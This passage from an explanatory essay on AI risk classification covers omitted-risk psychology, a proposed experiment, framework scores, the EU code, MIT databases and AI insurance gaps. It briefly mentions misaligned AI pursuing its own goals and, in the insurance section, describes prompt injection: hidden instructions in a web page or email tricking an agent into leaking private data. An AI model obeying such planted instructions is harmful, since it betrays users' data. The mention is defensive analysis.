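*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that the remedy can backfire. In one experiment, people who generated more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a lower share than people who generated fewer. The longer task felt harder, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other problems existed. Further experiments suggested that this happens to people who know relatively little about the subject, while those who know more rely on the causes they recall. The more knowledgeable people were also less biased overall, but they still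 did not fully allow for the missing branches.

Asking "what else could go wrong?" should therefore work better with experts than with beginners. It should help less with new technologies, because even experts have few past failures to recall. A specialist who struggles to name a fifth way an AI system could cause a disaster may lack experience, even if many more ways exist.

### What carries over to risk classifications

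These experiments are a good reason not to rely on an "other" category to make up for omissions. If the hypothetical AI company in the first worked example derived its list of hazards from its four countermeasures and added "other" at the end, readers would probably still give too little weight to dangers like the market crash, and might also underestimate the total risk.

The results apply less directly to risks that a scheme names and then sets aside. Class 9 accidents and Google DeepMind's structural risks both had a heading and a description. People neglected these risks because someone had decided not to analyse them, rather than because they forgot the risks existed.

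Some missing risks are also easier to remember than others. Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimate deaths from unspectacular ones that kill one person at a time, such as diabetes. If a list left out a machine that turns on its makers, most readers would probably still think of it because they have seen it in films, but gradual disempowerment is much easier to forget.

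Slovic and colleagues list several things that experts, too, commonly overlook, including slow, cumulative effects and shared causes of failure. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. A team that listed risks by going through its safeguards one at a time could easily miss a shared cause like this.

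But nobody in the car experiments removed a branch because it lacked a countermeasure. The researchers chose the branches, and every cause on the tree was an ordinary fault that a garage could fix. The participants estimated percentages from a diagram and did not have a team, several days or a method such as HAZOP. HAZOP's guide words might have led them back to the ignition system. However, a list on which every risk has a safeguard might reassure people more than a randomly shortened one, and so make them less inclined to search for missing risks.

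### A direct test

A study could test the claim about mitigations by giving teams different risk classifications for the same system. Suppose the system is an AI agent that orders medicines for a group of hospitals, and a panel of experts has identified eight hazards of similar likelihood and severity. Each team gets a description of the agent from which a careful reader could work out all eight hazards, and a catalogue of safeguards that covers only four.

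The researchers would choose those four at random for each team, so a hazard with a safeguard in one team's catalogue would have none in another's. Otherwise the hazards without safeguards might be the stranger ones, which people would overlook under any classification.

Each team would then use one of three forms. All three would have four headings and an "other" box, because the equal-shares effect could distort a comparison between forms of different lengths.

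| Form | Its four headings |
|---|---|
| By countermeasure | The four hazards that have a safeguard |
| Random | Two hazards with a safeguard and two without, chosen by lot |
| Complete | Four broader headings that together cover all eight hazards |

The teams would estimate the total expected harm and each heading's share of it, list any hazards they thought were missing, and divide a budget between existing safeguards and research into new ones. The budget task matters because a team might remember a hazard and still do nothing about it.

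If teams using the countermeasure form spent much less on hazards without safeguards than teams using the complete form, that would support the claim that classifications built around mitigations hide such hazards. If teams overlooked missing hazards equally often with the countermeasure and random forms, the harm would come from omitting hazards, whatever the reason for the omission. If they overlooked more with the countermeasure form, seeing a safeguard beside every heading might be making them complacent.

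Half the teams using each form would get twenty minutes, and the other half would get a day and a trained leader with a set of guide words. If the forms led to different results only in the short sessions, that would suggest that these classifications mislead casual readers but do little harm to a team that searches properly.

The study would need about 378 participants, ideally with experience of risk analysis. That figure assumes that 70 per cent of teams with the complete form, but only 40 per cent with the countermeasure form, would fund research on at least one hazard that had no safeguard. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires about 42 teams for each of the three forms, with three people in a team. A cheaper first version could give the forms to individuals online for twenty minutes, but its results shouldn't be taken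 as evidence about trained teams.

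## Lists of AI risks compared with lists of AI mitigations

Several research groups have tried to measure the gaps in company frameworks and public databases. Their counts can show how rarely companies promise to look for new risks, and how rarely anyone matches a list of mitigations to a list of risks. They don't measure how a classification affects the people who use it, which would take an experiment like the one just described.

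### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They work at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management, and took their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

A company gets 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 10 per cent if it only acknowledges it, 25 per cent for partial treatment, and up to 100 per cent for fuller treatment. A firm promise scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". The criteria carry different weights and fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent in these areas. Its average of 34 per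 cent was the highest overall score, and the median was 18 per cent.

Nine companies scored zero on identifying unknown risks, and none scored more than 10 per cent. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 hinted that people testing a model might come across new risks, but no company described a process for finding them. Scores for measures against loss of control were nearly as low. The median was 6 per cent, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 30 per cent.

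The low scores on loss of control may partly reflect gaps in scientific knowledge. Companies that named this risk mostly described research they were doing, and Stelling and colleagues accept that this could be reasonable while nobody knows which mitigations will work. This justification is weaker for unknown risks, because methods of searching for hazards already exist, including HAZOP and open-ended testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave without looking for a particular danger.

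Companies can't solve the problem by copying each other, either. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best-scoring practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median, but only 10 per cent on unknown risks.

Most of the companies also gave little or no explanation for the risks they left out. Cohere was unusually explicit about excluding nuclear and radiological weapons and AI systems that act or replicate by themselves. It argued that studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". OpenAI's measurement criterion can also keep a risk off the main list because the research on it is poor.

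### What the scores leave out

The scores' main limitation is that they measure written commitments, not what companies do. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety document. Anthropic got no credit for the open-ended testing it described in a 2022 research paper, because the practice was not in its framework. Meta narrowly outscored Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, put Google DeepMind far ahead. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

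The score of zero also excludes the search for new risks after a model's release, which separate criteria cover. Meta and Cohere each scored 50 per cent on one of these criteria. Meta planned regular workshops with experts and was prepared to add new kinds of risk to its assessments.

Some of the scores are out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 and has revised several times since. Google has updated its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1. OpenAI still appears to use the version of its Preparedness Framework that they scored, but it now also has a Frontier Governance Framework.

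xAI and Google both updated their frameworks during the assessment and lost points on some criteria. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments, and Google removed the names of the councils that oversee its decisions. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether such changes reflect experience or weaker standards unless the company explains them.

### The search that the EU code requires

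The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes much of what SaferAI found missing. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks, including cyber offence and loss of control, all of which OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also covers.

The code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer has to list the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using sources such as research, past incidents and information about similar models. It then analyses each risk and decides which are systemic. The code's examples of what to consider include major accidents and the concentration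 of power. Developers must also do some open-ended testing of their models to find unexpected behaviour.

This fills much of the gap on paper. A framework that described such a process in detail should score well above 10 per cent on SaferAI's criterion, and the developer could list a risk before anyone had a mitigation for it.

The code is weaker at the next step, where the developer decides which of the listed risks are systemic. A developer could, for instance, leave out the market crash from the first worked example on the grounds that the danger does not come from its own model. Outsiders may also struggle to check the search for risks, since developers send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and may publish only summaries.

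SaferAI's scores don't measure whether companies follow the code. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance document in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored its Responsible Scaling Policy, which they considered more comprehensive. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

### MIT's two databases

A developer searching for further risks could start with the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a public database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier lists. The initiative sorted these into seven domains and 24 subdomains, mostly by the harm or its source. Whether a countermeasure exists doesn't affect where a risk is placed. The market crash would belong under "multi-agent risks", and gradual disempowerment fits at least partly under "loss of human agency and autonomy". Because the database is compiled from published lists, it can't include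 a risk that nobody has published.

The same group built the separate database of 831 mitigations mentioned at the start, using 13 documents from governments, researchers and standards bodies. They sorted the mitigations by type of action. For instance, testing and auditing has 127 entries, and aligning models with human values has nine.

These numbers are weak evidence that alignment is neglected, because they depend heavily on how finely each document divides its advice. Two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the 831 entries. An entry can also stand for a large research programme or for a form that someone fills in once.

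To find which risks have no mitigation, someone has to match each mitigation to the risks it addresses, because even a perfect count of mitigations would not show this. Saeri and colleagues, who built the mitigation database, considered grouping its entries by risk but found that other groupings fit more of them. They called matching the lists of risks and mitigations "a critical next step".

MIT does not appear to have published a list matching AI mitigations to risks. In early 2026, the web page for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* described links from each mitigation to its source, supporting evidence and category, but none to the risks.

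Much of the raw material is available, because many of the 13 documents already connect their mitigations to risks:

| How the document connects mitigations to risks | Documents | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly | 7 | 539 |
| Only by mentioning risks in the descriptions | 2 | 221 |
| Not at all | 4 | 71 |

About 65 per cent of the mitigations come from documents that explicitly link mitigations to risks. One of these documents matches "implement AI alignment validation system" to the risk that an AI pursues its own goals. A combined table would mark this risk as having a mitigation, although nobody yet has a reliable way to check that a very capable system is aligned.

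Broad mitigations would cause a similar problem. "Risk management" has 125 entries, and a lenient researcher could tick it for all 24 subdomains. The table would then have no empty rows, even if some risks had no effective mitigation. To be useful, it would have to record how much each mitigation helps and how good the evidence is.

### How much mitigation might help

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes an MIT Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, in which 272 experts judged how severe the harm from each of the 24 kinds of risk would be by 2030. The experts considered two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no further safeguards specific to AI. In the other, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

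In the first scenario, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Their answers in the second scenario are estimates of the residual risk, and the difference between their answers in the two scenarios is a rough estimate of how far mitigation would reduce each risk. If a risk was severe in the first scenario and nearly as severe in the second, the experts would in effect be saying that no practical countermeasure exists.

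Unlike a table of ticks, this approach can detect a countermeasure that exists but does little. However, the second scenario combines everything that organisations might reasonably do, so the answers would not show which measure caused an improvement. The answers are also forecasts, and many of these risks have few past cases to base a forecast on.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

The main purpose of *Unmitigated?* was to compare the experts' judgements with what big companies say in public. The researchers took the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, then searched 539 annual reports, policies and other documents for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks.

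Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. Among the largest 1,000, the estimated share was 62 per cent. The experts' five most severe risks got very different amounts of attention, as this table shows, with discrimination included for comparison:

| Risk | Among the experts' five most severe? | Acknowledged by the 100 largest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No | 41% |
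| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 35% |
| False information | Yes | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | Yes | 0% |
| Power centralisation | Yes | 0% |

Across all the risks compared, severity and acknowledgement had no clear relationship. The correlation was −0.16, but with so few risks the margin of error runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible.

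Companies may not mention some risks because they have little to gain from announcing problems they can't fix. But the researchers suggest another reason, that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public. The details support this. A quarter of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the "devaluation of human creativity", but the examples from Disney, Apple and L'Oréal are about copyright. Only 3 per cent acknowledged inequality and unemployment. The IBM developers described earlier had similar priorities.

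The pattern also holds for companies that build general-purpose models. Of the 13 such companies in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment. The sample included only publicly listed companies, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which discuss misalignment at length.

Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported a mitigation and 68 acknowledged an AI risk, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging any AI risk. Saeri and colleagues had planned to match each reported mitigation to a risk, but the companies rarely gave enough detail.

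They also had trouble sorting the mitigations. Several people and a language model each labelled a random sample of 500 passages, and the researchers compared the results. For risks, they measured agreement by dividing the number of labels two coders shared by the number that either used. For example, if one coder chose "testing" and "monitoring" and another chose "testing" and "access control", the score would be 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33.

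Agreement between pairs of people was 0.48 to 0.64 on which risks a passage acknowledged, but only 0.24 to 0.42, presumably on the same measure, on which mitigations it reported. The researchers attribute the low agreement on mitigations to vague company statements and draft categories that were hard to tell apart. They have since revised the categories substantially.

If two careful readers put the same safeguard in different columns, counting mitigations may be a poor way to look for gaps, because an empty column may depend more on who sorted the safeguards than on which safeguards the company has. People agreed much better on whether a passage reported any mitigation. That simpler judgement could be enough to find unmitigated risks, provided that the company says which risk each mitigation is for.

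Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report which AI risks they face and which mitigation addresses each one. Existing reporting schemes don't reliably collect this information. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a list of controls with a reason for including or excluding each one, so it starts from countermeasures. The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme, introduced a more structured questionnaire in May 2026, but a company can still complete it without naming the AI risks it faces.

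### Responses to real incidents

A table with an incomplete list of mitigations can also make a risk seem to have no countermeasure when it has one. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, tested MIT's list of mitigation types against 9,705 records of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. They used a language model to extract what people had done in response and could classify the responses in 6,893 of the records.

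MIT's categories did not cover everything they found, so they added four:

- corrective and restrictive actions, such as switching off a feature
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as court cases
- financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation
- avoidance and denial.

They also added investigations and training to MIT's categories. The new types account for about 40 per cent of the labels they assigned. This probably overstates how much MIT had missed, because some of the new types overlap with MIT's categories. MIT had already listed emergency shutdowns as an example of incident response.

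MIT took its mitigations from documents that recommend what organisations should do, mainly those that develop or deploy the most capable AI systems. Measures that courts and regulators could take are easier to overlook in such a collection. Google DeepMind set structural risks aside partly because they need action by institutions outside the company. A list of only a developer's own safeguards would make it seem that nobody could reduce those risks.

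Avoidance and denial is different because denying a problem does nothing to reduce it. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can even prolong the harm by delaying information that regulators and the public need. They therefore call their scheme a taxonomy of responses instead of mitigations. Treating every response in it as a mitigation would mean counting a company's denial that anything had gone wrong.

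The other responses may not have worked either. Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what the articles reported, including promises, but did not check whether the promises were kept. In a sample of 375 extracted statements, a second language model rated 87 per cent as faithful to the source article.

News coverage also biases the records. Lawsuits are public but engineers' repairs usually aren't, so legal action probably makes up a larger share of recorded responses than of real ones. Two of the three databases supplied the first article linked to each incident, and the third supplied the first report, which may have appeared before anyone had time to respond. The method also covers only harms that have happened or come close enough to attract attention, so it can't show whether anyone is prepared for a kind of catastrophe that has never occurred.

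### An insurance table with visible gaps

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI perils with 26 insurance products and exclusions in a table of a kind that MIT's databases still lack. Insurance is a limited kind of mitigation because it pays for losses and usually doesn't prevent them. But the table is a good example of the method because most of the perils came from catalogues compiled by computer security experts, not from insurers' own lists of what they cover.

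Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 cells, using public material:

| What the insurer's public material indicates | Cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The product covers the peril | 243 | 17% |
| The product neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 9% |
| The product excludes it | 91 | 6% |
| Not applicable, or no public position | 969 | 68% |

The second row of this table is a useful addition to the ticks and blanks in the hypothetical company's table. Many older insurance policies don't mention AI, so nobody knows whether they would pay until someone makes a claim. A safety team could similarly mark an untested safeguard as uncertain.

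Most of the blank cells are uninformative. A policy for deepfake fraud has no reason to cover a model whose accuracy declines over time. A blank may also mean only that Leung and colleagues found no public information. To find a gap, a reader has to look along a whole row for a peril that no product covers:

| Peril | Products that claim to cover it |
|---|---|
| AI output infringes someone's copyright | 9 |
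| AI invents false information | 8 |
| Deepfake fraud | 3 |
| Staff use AI tools without approval | 0 |
| An agent has private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages out | 0 |
| A company exaggerates its use of AI to investors | 0 |
| A model that many companies rely on fails | 0 |

Even the figures above zero are upper limits, because Leung and colleagues counted a peril as covered if an insurer's marketing named it. They expect that reading the contracts would give lower figures.

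The number of insurance products that cover a peril is also a poor guide to how common that peril is. A companion paper compared the table with 3,054 incidents reported from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered declining accuracy, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent peril. The comparison is somewhat unfair because declining accuracy rarely makes the news, but it suggests that insurers don't simply follow the incident reports.

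The risks in the rows with a zero call for quite different responses. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email to trick an AI agent that reads it into sending out private data. The best protection is to remove one of the three abilities this attack requires, for example by preventing the agent from sending messages. For exaggerated claims to investors, the lack of insurance cover is probably good, because insuring a company against its own deliberate deception would encourage it to deceive.

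Leung and colleagues consider only the last row a new problem for insurers. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million when an AI model fails. The expected total loss is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, between about four and 16 companies will claim in most years, and an insurer can plan for that. If all the companies use the same model and any failure affects them all at once, there are no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in claims in the other. The average is the same, but an insurer that had set aside $20 million would be ruined.

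This is the only one of the 55 perils that Leung and colleagues class as systemic. Their table has no row for mass unemployment or gradual disempowerment, which is understandable in a study of commercial insurance.

Leung and colleagues identify this gap and compare six ways to fill it. Companies can already arrange a second supplier in case their main model fails, and some AI developers promise to cover certain legal claims against their customers. Next, groups of similar companies could pool their losses. Bonds that pay out after a major failure would be harder to design, because nobody has agreed on what event should trigger payment. Leung and colleagues expect a government guarantee to come last, since no failure has yet been costly enough to create political pressure for one.
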